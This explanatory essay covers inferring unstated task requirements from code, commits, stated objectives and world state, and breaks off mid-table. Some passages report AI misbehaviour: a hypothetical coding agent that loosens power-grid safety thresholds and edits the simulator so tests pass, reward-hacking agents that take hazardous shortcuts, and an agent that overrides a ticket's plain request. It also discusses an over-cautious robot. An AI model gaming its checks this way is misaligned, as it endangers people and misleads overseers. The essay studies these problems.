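# Inferring the unstated requirements of a task from the artifacts people leave behind

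## What an implicit requirement is, and why artifacts are evidence of it

An implicit requirement is a condition that the result of a task must meet even though the request does not state it. For example, someone who tells a phone assistant to delete old documents to free up space expects it to keep the current project and any file without a backup, without saying so. When people make requests of each other, the listener fills in the unstated requirements from what both already know, mostly without noticing.

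The gap matters more now that people hand work to AI agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code through software tools. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, describe such tools as taking goals in ordinary language, breaking them into tasks, and writing or running code with little human intervention. The goals tend to be thin. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, sorted 718 opening requests from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents by the information they held. In 88% of them there was a statement of the problem and at most some incidental extra, such as a link or a date. The share was 7% in two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from curated bug reports and feature requests. Only about 5% of the real requests gave the agent the desired behaviour or the reason for wanting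 a new feature. (The count covers the first message of each session. Some users surely said more later, so it measures what an agent has to go on at the start.)

When Kim and colleagues cut benchmark tasks down to resemble real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. This loss is smaller than one might expect, probably because the agents recovered a good deal of the missing information from the code. The loss is much larger when the description of the failure may also be removed. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed one to three categories of information, such as error messages, from bug reports, and one agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

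People have already expressed much of what a request omits in the artifacts they leave behind. An artifact is anything people made or changed earlier that an agent can inspect, such as code, a note explaining a change, or a room somebody arranged. AI alignment researchers study how a machine can infer people's goals from artifacts. Software engineers use specification mining, which automatically derives likely rules for a program from its code, runs or documentation.

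### What programmers leave behind

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which GNU's *VCS Concepts* describes as storing each file's current state and its history of changes, which is enough to rebuild any earlier version. A commit adds one set of changes to that history, with a message from the author describing them. Years later, anyone can look up which commit introduced a given line and read its message.

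Some artifacts sit inside the code. The official conventions of the programming language Python define a docstring as text that appears as the first statement of a function, class, method or module. Programmers use it to tell other programmers what that code is for. The program runs the same way even if the docstring is years out of date. A test is a short program that runs part of the main program on a chosen input and checks the result against the answer its author expects. Unlike a docstring, a test fails visibly when the code stops matching it.

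A specification is a statement of what a program must do, written in prose, logic or executable checks. An agent with a complete specification would have little left to infer, but most projects have only fragments of one, scattered across docstrings, tests and commit messages that different people wrote at different times for different reasons.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented, though the fact about telephones behind it is real. A company's repository contains a function, `normalize_phone`, that turns a phone number as people write it inside a country into the international form:

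```python
def normalize_phone(raw, country):
    """Return the number in international form.

    Returns None for unparseable input.
    """
    digits = ""
    for ch in raw:
        if ch in "0123456789":
            digits = digits + ch
    if country not in CODES or len(digits) < 6:
        return None
    if digits[0] == "0":
        if country == "IT":
            digits = "0" + digits[1:]
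        else:
            digits = digits[1:]
    return "+" + CODES[country] + digits
```

The function collects the digits and returns `None` (Python's value for "nothing") if the country is unknown or there are too few digits. Otherwise, it drops any leading zero and puts the country code in front. An uncommented branch for Italy removes the leading zero and then puts it back. This doesn't change the digits, but it keeps Italian numbers from reaching the line below, which would remove the zero.

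The repository has one test for this function, which checks that the French number `01 23 45 67 89` becomes `+33123456789`. It also has a commit from several years ago that added the Italian branch, with the message "fix IT numbers: billing calls failed without the 0".

A developer now gives a coding agent this request: "make normalize_phone faster and clean it up".

Italian landline numbers keep their leading zero when dialed from abroad. In most other countries that use a leading zero, it is a prefix for domestic calls, and callers from abroad leave it out. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for its phone-number library, the library usually strips the prefix but stores Italy's zero because callers from abroad need it. A Rome number that starts with 06 therefore starts with +39 06 in international form. Italian mobile numbers start with 3, so the branch doesn't affect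 them, and someone who tried the function on a few of them would see no reason for the branch.

The literal request leaves nearly everything open. It gives no target speed. "Clean up" might cover the slow loop, the Italian branch, both, or the variable names. The developer did not say whether the code must still return `None` for bad input, or whether anyone still bills customers in Italy.

### Where the missing information can come from

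Some of what a request leaves unsaid can be found in the artifacts. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 completed changes to 31 real projects and listed what a developer needed to know that the original request left out, an average of 4.53 points per task. One request concerned a bug in OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, where importing tab-separated files stripped spaces from the ends of values even when the user had turned trimming off. The request did not mention that comma-separated files, which the same importer handles, had to keep behaving exactly as before. An agent can find that out by reading the importer's code and noticing what else depends on it.

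Agents often fail to infer unstated requirements. Zhou and colleagues ran three agent programs with six models each, and used another model to identify the earliest stage at which each failed run went wrong. In most of the pairings, missing or misunderstood requirements were the largest cause, with 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failing for that reason. The agents did best at recovering the general intent of a request and worse on matters closer to the code, such as naming conventions and the exact meaning of data structures. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, earned about 42% of the points in each of those two categories. A weakness of the answer key is that it draws on the finished change. Two of the researchers checked every point against the evidence, but a list made with hindsight can still include choices that the requester would have been happy to see made differently.

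Other missing information comes from general knowledge and need not be in any file. A phone number is for calling people, so a faster function that produces numbers nobody can dial is no improvement. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios that rely heavily on such knowledge, including the request to delete old documents. In another, a user at a medical appointment asks for Do Not Disturb but probably still wants calls from emergency contacts. The agent can find the appointment on the simulated phone, but it must already know that a person in this position would want an exception. The best of 16 models met every condition in 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure is a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

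An agent that knows Europe's numbering rules could justify the branch for the Italian zero without opening the history. An agent that knows nothing about telephones could still justify it from the commit message, which records that this company made calls to Italy and that the calls failed. General knowledge supplies the dialling rule but not these facts about the company.

Only the requester knows the remaining requirements. How fast a function needs to be depends on whether it runs ten times a night or a million times an hour, and on what annoyed the developer that morning. If the company stopped serving Italy last month and nobody has touched the code since, nothing in the repository shows the change. An agent can only ask about such requirements or guess. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), models had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones, but asking a simulated user about incomplete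 requests improved their performance by up to 74% over working without asking.

An agent shouldn't ask the requester about everything that the files and general knowledge fail to settle. Vijayvargiya and colleagues separate questions that a user can plausibly answer ("What URL appears in the error message?") from questions that a typical user cannot ("What is the internal state of the cache manager?"). To answer the second, the agent has to run the program and look. They count information as missing if the request lacks it and the agent needs it to make a correct change without relying on assumptions it can't check. The old commit message supplies some of that information, because without it, an agent that leaves the Italian branch alone is assuming that somebody had a reason for it.

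### Why a trace of a choice is evidence of a goal

People routinely infer goals from objects. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review the psychology and divide this inference into noticing that a person has been at work, reconstructing what the person did, and explaining why. Adults can reconstruct a whole sequence of someone's actions from a few cookie crumbs or an arrangement of blocks. A model that infers which goals would sensibly have produced the trace predicts their answers with quantitative accuracy, while simpler models based on surface features do not. Young children shown a picture of a dresser with some drawers left open can judge whether the person who opened them knew where to look.

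The inference works because an artifact is the outcome of a choice. Somebody could have made it differently or not at all, and people tend to choose what serves their goals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave this idea a general form. They wrote about robots and used household examples, such as shoes standing in a neat row at the entrance, which did not line themselves up. Their claim is that many kinds of human behaviour, from a demonstration to pressing the off switch, amount to a choice from a set of options that is approximately the best one for what the person wants. The formula for such a noisy choice is

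P(choice | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice under that goal)

The left side is the probability that a person with a given goal makes a given choice. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities, we compute the right side for every option and divide each result by the total. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so a modest advantage in value can become a large advantage in probability. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people pick the option that serves them best. They choose at random when β is zero, and almost always pick the best option when β is large. The value of a choice is the value of what it leads to. For a line of code, that means what the program does with that line in it.

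An agent sees the choice and wants the goal, so it has to run the formula backwards. Bayes' rule does this:

P(goal | choice) = P(choice | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(choice)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone looked at the artifact. P(choice) is the overall probability of the choice, summed over all the goals the person might have had. The result is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the choice.

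Suppose a program that prints a list of customers has a line that sorts the list by surname before printing it. If the people who read the list need it in alphabetical order, writing the line is worth 2. If nobody cares about the order, writing it is worth −1, because it takes a little effort and brings no benefit. Leaving it out is worth 0 in both cases. With β at 1, a programmer who needs the order writes the line with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 0.88. A programmer who doesn't care about the order writes it with probability e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.27. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the order matters is 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

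| β | P(line, if order matters) | P(line, if it does not) | Posterior that order matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The posterior depends on the prior as much as on the choice. With β at 1, an agent that starts by giving alphabetical order a probability of 0.1 ends up at about 0.27. The evidence comes entirely from the difference between the two middle columns. If the programmer's editing software inserts the sorting line into every new file, the line is there under either goal, so the posterior equals the prior. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report the same pattern in people, who stop inferring from an orderly scene that a person was involved when gravity could have produced the order.

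The wording of a request is also a choice, so it is evidence of what the person wants. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water", which it could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted the robot to stay still could have said so more easily, which suggests that they wanted something else. Similarly, a `normalize_phone` that immediately returned `None` for every input would be very fast and very clean, but a developer who wanted that would not have worded the request this way. The formula also covers an objective that a designer has written for a machine, which inverse reward design treats as evidence of what the designer wants.

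Several artifacts can give stronger evidence than one. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate choices, assuming the choices are independent once the goal is fixed. In the example, a second program with its own sorting line, by a programmer who made the decision independently, would raise the posterior from 0.77 to about 0.91. But programmers copy a lot of code, and a line pasted in as part of a block adds almost no evidence. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner write that observers suspect copying when two people produce the same inefficient design, but that two people who produce the same efficient design may each have found it alone. An odd construction that appears in five files is therefore weaker evidence than five separate decisions would be.

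In any real case, we have to guess both β and the options the person had, because we observe neither. β ought to be lower for a hurried fix at midnight than for code that three colleagues reviewed. Jeon and colleagues point out that when the set of options is implicit, the machine may assume the wrong set and so infer the wrong goal. A programmer who wrote a slow loop because the faster built-in function did not exist yet, or because they had never heard of it, was not choosing slow code over fast code. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong enough, the machine can end up with a worse objective than a designer would have written by hand.

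## Inverse reward design: treating the stated objective as evidence

A reward function assigns a number to everything a machine might do, and the machine looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Designers often get these functions wrong, usually because the machine later encounters situations they didn't have in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the machine treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

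"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her reward function covers the lawns and dirt paths she expects, but it has no penalty for lava. When Rob encounters lava, following the function literally may lead it to drive straight in.

The function Alice wrote is the proxy reward, and the objective she wants achieved is the true reward. Inverse reward design (IRD) looks for the true rewards that would have made this proxy a good one to write for the places Alice had in mind. A true reward that heavily penalises lava qualifies, and so does one that doesn't penalise it, because on a map without lava her proxy produces the right behaviour in either case. Rob should therefore be fairly sure about grass and quite unsure about lava.

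### How the inference works

The map Alice had in mind is the training environment, written M̃. It fixes the layout and the possible moves but contains no reward. Each path ξ through the map has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the value of a path is wᵀφ(ξ), the sum of each feature times its weight. The proxy has weights w̃ and the true reward has weights w*.

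IRD applies the noisy-choice formula to the act of writing a reward function. Take any proxy that Alice might write, and work out how a robot following it would behave on the training map. Average the features of the paths this robot would take, and call the result φ̃. What Alice cares about is the true value of that behaviour, w*ᵀφ̃, so

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w*ᵀφ̃)

Here β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. The proxy's weights enter the formula only through the behaviour they produce on the training map. If that map has no lava, the weight she gave lava doesn't affect the result.

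Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over true rewards:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × wᵀφ̃) ÷ Z̃(w)

The normalising constant Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β × wᵀφ̃) over every proxy Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. Despite its name, it varies with the candidate w, so Rob can't leave it out. Without it, a candidate that put a high value on every path would seem to explain any proxy. Dividing by Z̃(w) compares the behaviour Alice's proxy produces with the behaviour other proxies would have produced.

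This constant is very expensive to compute. There are usually infinitely many possible proxies, and for each one Rob has to solve a planning problem just to find out how a robot would behave under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. In the first, Rob draws a random sample of proxies, plans for each, and adds up only those. (It helped to include the candidate w itself in the sample.)

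The second replaces the total over proxies with a total over paths, raised to the power β:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Rob works out how the proxy would make it behave on the training map, then infers a reward as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more Rob trusts Alice as a designer, the larger β is.

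### A small case by hand

Suppose the training map has two paths to the target, one across four cells of grass and the other across six cells of dirt. Alice's proxy gives −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell. It gives lava a weight of 0 because she never thought about it. A robot following this proxy takes the dirt path because it scores −6, while the grass path scores −12.

Rob starts by giving equal probability to three candidates for the true reward. Two agree with the proxy on dirt and grass, but one gives each lava cell +10 and the other gives it −10. In the third, grass is no worse than dirt. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that β is 1, that a robot always takes the best path, and that Alice could choose between only two proxies, one leading to each path.

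Under the first two candidates, the dirt path is worth −6 and the grass path −12, so the probability that Alice would write the proxy that leads to dirt is e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 0.998. Under the third, the paths are worth −6 and −4, so the probability is e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 0.12. Dividing each candidate's probability by the sum for all the candidates gives the posterior.

Now Rob reaches a new map, where it can either go around on six cells of dirt or take a shortcut over two cells of dirt and two of lava.

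| Candidate true reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Posterior | Value of lava shortcut | Value of dirt path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lava good | −1 | −3 | +10 | 0.47 | +18 | −6 |
| Lava bad | −1 | −3 | −10 | 0.47 | −22 | −6 |
| Grass harmless | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.06 | −2 | −6 |
| Average, weighted by posterior | | | | | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | | | | | −22 | −6 |

The proxy was good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava. A larger β would make the third candidate less likely, but it would never separate the first two, because even a perfect designer would have written the same proxy for that map under either one.

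### Using the uncertainty

An obvious next step is to pick the path with the highest expected reward. In the example, this sends Rob over the lava, because −2 beats −6. Rewards here are weighted sums, so averaging a path's value over the candidates gives the same answer as using the average weights. The average weight on lava is 0, which is what Alice's proxy had in the first place. Rob has gone to the trouble of working out that it knows nothing about lava and then acted as if it knew that lava was harmless. (Averaging doesn't always go this badly. If the candidates for lava had been 0 and −100, the average would have kept Rob away.)

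Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest value under any of them is as high as possible:

best path = argmax over ξ of (min over i of wᵢᵀφ(ξ))

The shortcut's lowest value is −22 and the dirt path's is −6, so Rob goes around.

The robot can take the minimum over the candidates once for the whole path or separately at every step, and this choice made a large difference in practice. Taking it at every step is more pessimistic, because a different candidate can be the worst one each time, but it kept the robot out of lava much more reliably. This is probably because the robot has only a finite sample of candidates. With one minimum for the whole path, a single candidate in the sample has to be right about every dangerous kind of terrain at once.

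Worst-case planning also depends on the choice of zero point. If we measure every option relative to option B, then B scores 0 under every candidate reward, and option A wins only if it scores above 0 under all of them. The same rule favours A if we measure relative to A instead, so the planner needs a sensible default to compare against. The default that worked best was the average features of the behaviour the proxy produced on the training map, which makes an unsure robot fall back on something like what it would have done there.

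### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and worst-case planning.

In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise lava, but the weight its proxy reward gave to lava was meaningless. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target, so a robot that took its proxy reward literally could mistake lava for the goal. An IRD robot had no reason to favour either sensor, so it headed for a target that both sensors registered as one.

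In both conditions, somebody had already built the right features, including one for lava. The harder latent-feature conditions had no such features. The robot observed each cell only as 50 noisy numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. In another, the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as one of those three, then based the reward on the labels.

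IRD robots touched lava less often than literal ones in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, and the results with raw numbers were about the same. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, because it had only three labels, none of them for lava, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava cell on a map as "target".

These results are stronger evidence for the inference than for the whole system. The only outcome measured was whether the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The researchers had also chosen their planning method by comparing variants on the side-effect and reward-hacking problems, so the results on those problems are probably inflated. The raw-number condition is better evidence, since the robot avoided a danger that neither it nor the designer had a name for.

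### Overcaution, missing hypotheses and careless designers

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the table above, Rob gives up a possible +18 to avoid a possible −22, and it would do the same if the possible gain were +1,000. The researchers expected the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

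In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues worked out how a machine could choose such questions. In their example, Alice wants software that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first proxy counts only the price, and the software picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, the software picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she thinks the job is done. She has forgotten about overnight flights, because the software never wrongly chose one during her tests.

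IRD can detect that Alice's view of overnight flights is unknown, but it can't determine what that view is. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so she must mind an overnight flight more than paying the extra $2. Neither flight is her first choice, and her finished proxy would never have shown which of the two she prefers. The machine looks for questions whose answers it can't predict but that Alice should find easy.

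In simulations with 20 features, asking small questions chosen at random led to lower regret (the true reward lost compared with the best available behaviour) than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers, and choosing the questions actively reduced regret further. But the simulated designers chose their answers using the same noisy-choice formula, with the same β, that the machine used to interpret them, and real people may find it harder to choose between two bad flights.

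Questions about the training environment also can't reveal the weight of something that isn't in it. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this for lava, which someone must first put on a map. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the machine proposes new environments to the designer, choosing those most likely to expose a fault in the reward. In driving simulations with a simulated designer, this worked better than picking environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one useful case, the self-driving car crashed on a road that was nearly empty, with just two other cars on it. The method still depends on a simulator that can produce cases nobody thought of.

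IRD also can't recover the true reward if the prior gives it no probability. If Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. Language models can partly solve this by writing new candidates as they go. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes goals in words after each round of conversation, removes those that no longer fit and ranks the rest. This makes the list of candidates open-ended, though the model may still never propose the right goal.

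The model of the designer is also simple: it assumes a single reliability β and errors that follow no pattern. The central assumption, that a proxy works well where its designer tried it, has some support from practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that, among teams with published work on self-driving cars, all eight that described how they designed their reward functions had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the behaviour looked right. The assumption that errors follow no pattern is less plausible, because a designer who forgets overnight flights today will probably forget them next week too.

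*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises a more basic problem with any objective that a designer fixes in advance. A very capable agent can safely maximise a proxy only if the proxy contains enough information about the true reward, and the paper proves a lower bound on how much. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, times the number of fallback outcomes the agent needs because it can't reach most of them. In one example, a coding agent runs software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

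Worst-case planning alone doesn't avoid this bound, because the worst-case value of each outcome is just another fixed reward. But the proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of any other. In Lavaland, nearly the opposite is true, because a single weight sets the value of every lava cell on every map. Most software probably falls between these two cases. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting what the agent can do, or letting it keep learning what the designer wants through feedback, questions and the environment.

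### Several proxies for several environments

A designer who wants one reward function to work everywhere often finds that a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and then combine them. As with several independent artifacts, the probabilities multiply:

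P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ)

Each proxy only has to be correct for its own environment. One written for a room with a vase doesn't have to handle people correctly, because another proxy can cover them.

Unlike the Lavaland and flight studies, this one used real people, with thirty setting rewards for grid maps and sixty for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. On average, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing a single reward for all of them, and the result had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of the gain could have come from the IRD inference rather than from splitting up the task, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single reward, but the separate rewards still did better.

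The advantage was largest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, each one was as hard as the whole problem, and the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also saw the behaviour they were supposed to produce, so their task was easier than that of a designer who has to work out what good behaviour looks like.

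### Reading an instruction the way a listener does

People interpret speech in a similar way, by considering what else the speaker could have said, as with the robot told not to go into the water. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. Probabilistic models of it start with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at face value. A speaker chooses words that will have the intended effect on this listener, and a pragmatic listener infers the speaker's meaning from those words. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that IRD has the same structure. The designer is the speaker, the proxy is the sentence, and a robot that follows the proxy exactly is the literal listener.

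*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to language. A speaker teaching someone to gather mushrooms can either give an instruction ("pick that one") or describe a feature ("blue ones are poisonous"). The best choice depends on the speaker's horizon, which is the number of mushroom patches they are considering. In simulations, speakers considering only the present patch often gave instructions, while those considering more than two patches gave only descriptions, which are useful in places neither person has seen yet.

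A pragmatic listener who knew the speaker's horizon chose better mushrooms in later patches than a literal listener did. But a pragmatic listener who assumed a long horizon when the speaker was thinking only of the present patch inferred too much from what the speaker said, and did worse than the literal listener. Inferring the horizon along with the reward was safer. It led to more cautious conclusions because the listener allowed for the speaker's sentence being either a general rule or a remark about one mushroom.

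Pragmatic listening also requires knowing the speaker's situation and preferences, as *Position* (2026) notes. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested language models on building instructions that left out details the context could supply, and found them better at filling these gaps than at noticing when a speaker didn't want them filled. When the speaker expected them to use the context, GPT did so in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. When the speaker meant the words literally, and feedback showed that the contextual reading was often wrong, GPT dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%, while Claude stayed at 92.4%.

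### A software ticket as a proxy

A ticket, which is a written request for a change to a program, is like the proxy in IRD, and the cases its author had in mind are like the training environment. The analogy is inexact because a ticket has no weights and nobody has a formula for how well it describes what its author wants.

The developer who asked for `normalize_phone` to be made faster and cleaned up was probably looking at the slow loop, and perhaps thinking of numbers like the French one in the test. On those numbers, versions with and without the Italian branch give the same results, so the request fits a developer who still needs Italian numbers just as well as one who doesn't. An agent that deletes the branch because the request never mentions Italy is making Rob's mistake with lava. An agent that plans for the worst case would keep the branch, since keeping it leaves a few untidy lines,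 while deleting it might make billing calls fail. The old commit message is like a second proxy, written for an environment that did contain Italian numbers.

The analogy has weak points. Rob knows exactly which map Alice used, but a coding agent has to guess what the author of a ticket was thinking about, using clues such as an attached error message or the name of a file. If the agent wrongly assumes that the developer was thinking about the Italian branch, it may read "clean it up" as permission to remove that branch. Worst-case planning is also harder to use in a codebase, because almost any edit could break something for somebody, and an agent that took every such possibility seriously would never clean anything up.

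Recent work on language-model agents has mostly built on the wider framework of assistance games, in which a person and a machine work toward the same goal but only the person knows what it is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) represents the possible goals as sentences instead of weights, which suits tickets better, and uses them to decide when a question is worth asking. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that the usual way of training assistants, on people's ratings of single replies, discourages a model from staying uncertain about the goal or asking about it.

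Language models also start with knowledge that Rob lacked. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2025 into simple grid worlds drawn in text, without explaining the goal or the dangers. The models still identified a tile marked L as lava. In a boat-racing world, a reasoning version of Qwen3 inferred from the arrows on the map that it should complete laps, and scored 48 on the designers' hidden measure of good behaviour. A version without extended reasoning scored −9, which rose to 22 when the researchers told it the goal.

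But good behaviour in these worlds didn't always come from a correct inference. In another world, the reasoning model scored well for not avoiding a tile that could switch it off, but it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. All four models also took a shortcut through a hazardous area in a world where the hidden measure penalised doing so.

An agent can also infer too much and override what a request says. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task in cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects. The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, considered a solution that met the stated requirement. It then chose a different one to preserve an existing error, which the task had not asked for, and failed two of 69 tests. IRD leaves room for unstated wishes only where the proxy gives no guidance. It assigns a low probability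 to a candidate objective that makes the proxy's behaviour look bad in the cases the designer had in mind. By the same reasoning, an agent should doubt any inferred preference that conflicts with what the ticket plainly requests.

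## Inferring preferences from the state people have left behind

Inverse reward design needs a written objective. A robot can also learn from the place where it will work, because people have usually been living or working there for some time. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that these people have already partly arranged the place the way they want it, so its present state is evidence of their preferences.

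In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. A fragile vase stands on the direct path, and she forgets to mention it. The vase is still intact, even though Alice has been walking around the room for a while. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have walked into this one by now. The robot can infer that she took care to avoid it, and go around it too.

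The robot learns much less about whether Alice likes the carpet in the same room, because walking on it leaves no mark and the room would look the same either way. Jeon and colleagues describe a carpet that does show footprints and lies on one of two routes to the same place. If that carpet is pristine, people must have been taking the other route on purpose.

The intact vase is a frame property, something that should stay as it is while someone carries out a task. The term comes from the frame problem in early AI research, which is that a formal description of an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. The list of things that should stay the same is very long, and people easily forget items on it because those things are already the way they want them.

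### Adding up the possible histories

Shah and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot finds the world in a state sₙ and assumes that Alice has been acting in it for n steps. It doesn't know what she did. A history τ is one complete guess, consisting of a starting state s₀, Alice's action a₀, the state s₁ that followed, and so on up to sₙ. As in inverse reward design, a reward is a list of weights θ on features of the state, such as the number of broken vases. The probability of the observed state under a candidate reward is

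P(sₙ | θ) = sum of P(τ | θ) over every history τ that ends in sₙ

and the probability of one history is

P(τ | θ) = P(s₀) × P(a₀ | s₀, θ) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × P(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁, θ) × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

P(s₀) is the probability that the world started in that state. P(a₀ | s₀, θ) is the probability that Alice would take that action if her weights were θ. This is the noisy-choice formula with β fixed at 1, where the value of an action is roughly the total reward she can expect from then on. P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) is the probability that the action leads to the next state. These last terms are called the dynamics, and they include facts such as a vase breaking when someone walks into it and never mending itself. Only the terms for Alice's choices depend on θ, so all the evidence about her preferences comes through those choices.

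The robot then looks for the weights that make sₙ most probable, starting with a guess and improving it in small steps. Each history shifts the weights towards values that would make Alice more likely to act that way, and histories that are more probable, given sₙ and the current guess, have more influence. On a small grid, the robot can sum over all the histories exactly. Shah and colleagues also gave the weights a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior.

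Jeon and colleagues propose a slightly different formula, which treats the state itself as Alice's choice. It averages the value of all histories that end in that state, then compares this average with the averages for other states. Every history counts equally in the average, however unlikely Alice was to act that way, whereas in RLSP the plausible histories dominate.

In an invented example, Alice crosses a room with a vase in the middle. The straight route breaks the vase and has a penalty of 2, while the two routes around it have a penalty of 3 each. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the straight route with probability e⁻² ÷ (e⁻² + 2e⁻³), or 0.58, so the vase survives with probability 0.42. If she does care, and breaking it adds a penalty of 5, it survives with probability 0.99, so an intact vase is evidence that she cares about it.

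If the vase is in a far corner instead, the direct route costs 2 and goes nowhere near it, while the only other route costs 10 and breaks it. The table is based on a 50% prior probability that Alice cares about the vase, with each of her route choices independent of the others.

| Position of vase | Crossings | P(intact), if she doesn't care | P(intact), if she minds | Posterior that she minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
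| In the way | 1 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| In the way | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.91 | 0.9998 |
| Far corner | 1 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Far corner | 10 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Each time Alice crosses the room without breaking a vase in her path, we have stronger evidence that she wants it intact. A vase in the corner would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival is not evidence of her preferences.

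### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five grid worlds. The robot inferred weights from the state it found, combined them with a specified reward, and acted on the total. In every test except an easy version of one world, the specified reward left out something Alice wanted.

They compared RLSP with three baselines. The first was a literal robot that followed only the specified reward. The second was penalised whenever the features of the world differed from those it had found on arrival. The third used relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The researchers tuned the balance between the specified reward and whatever each method added to it separately for each method.

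| World | What Alice wants | Literal | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room with vase | Reach the door, vase intact | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | The same, with a moving train also intact | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Apples in the basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
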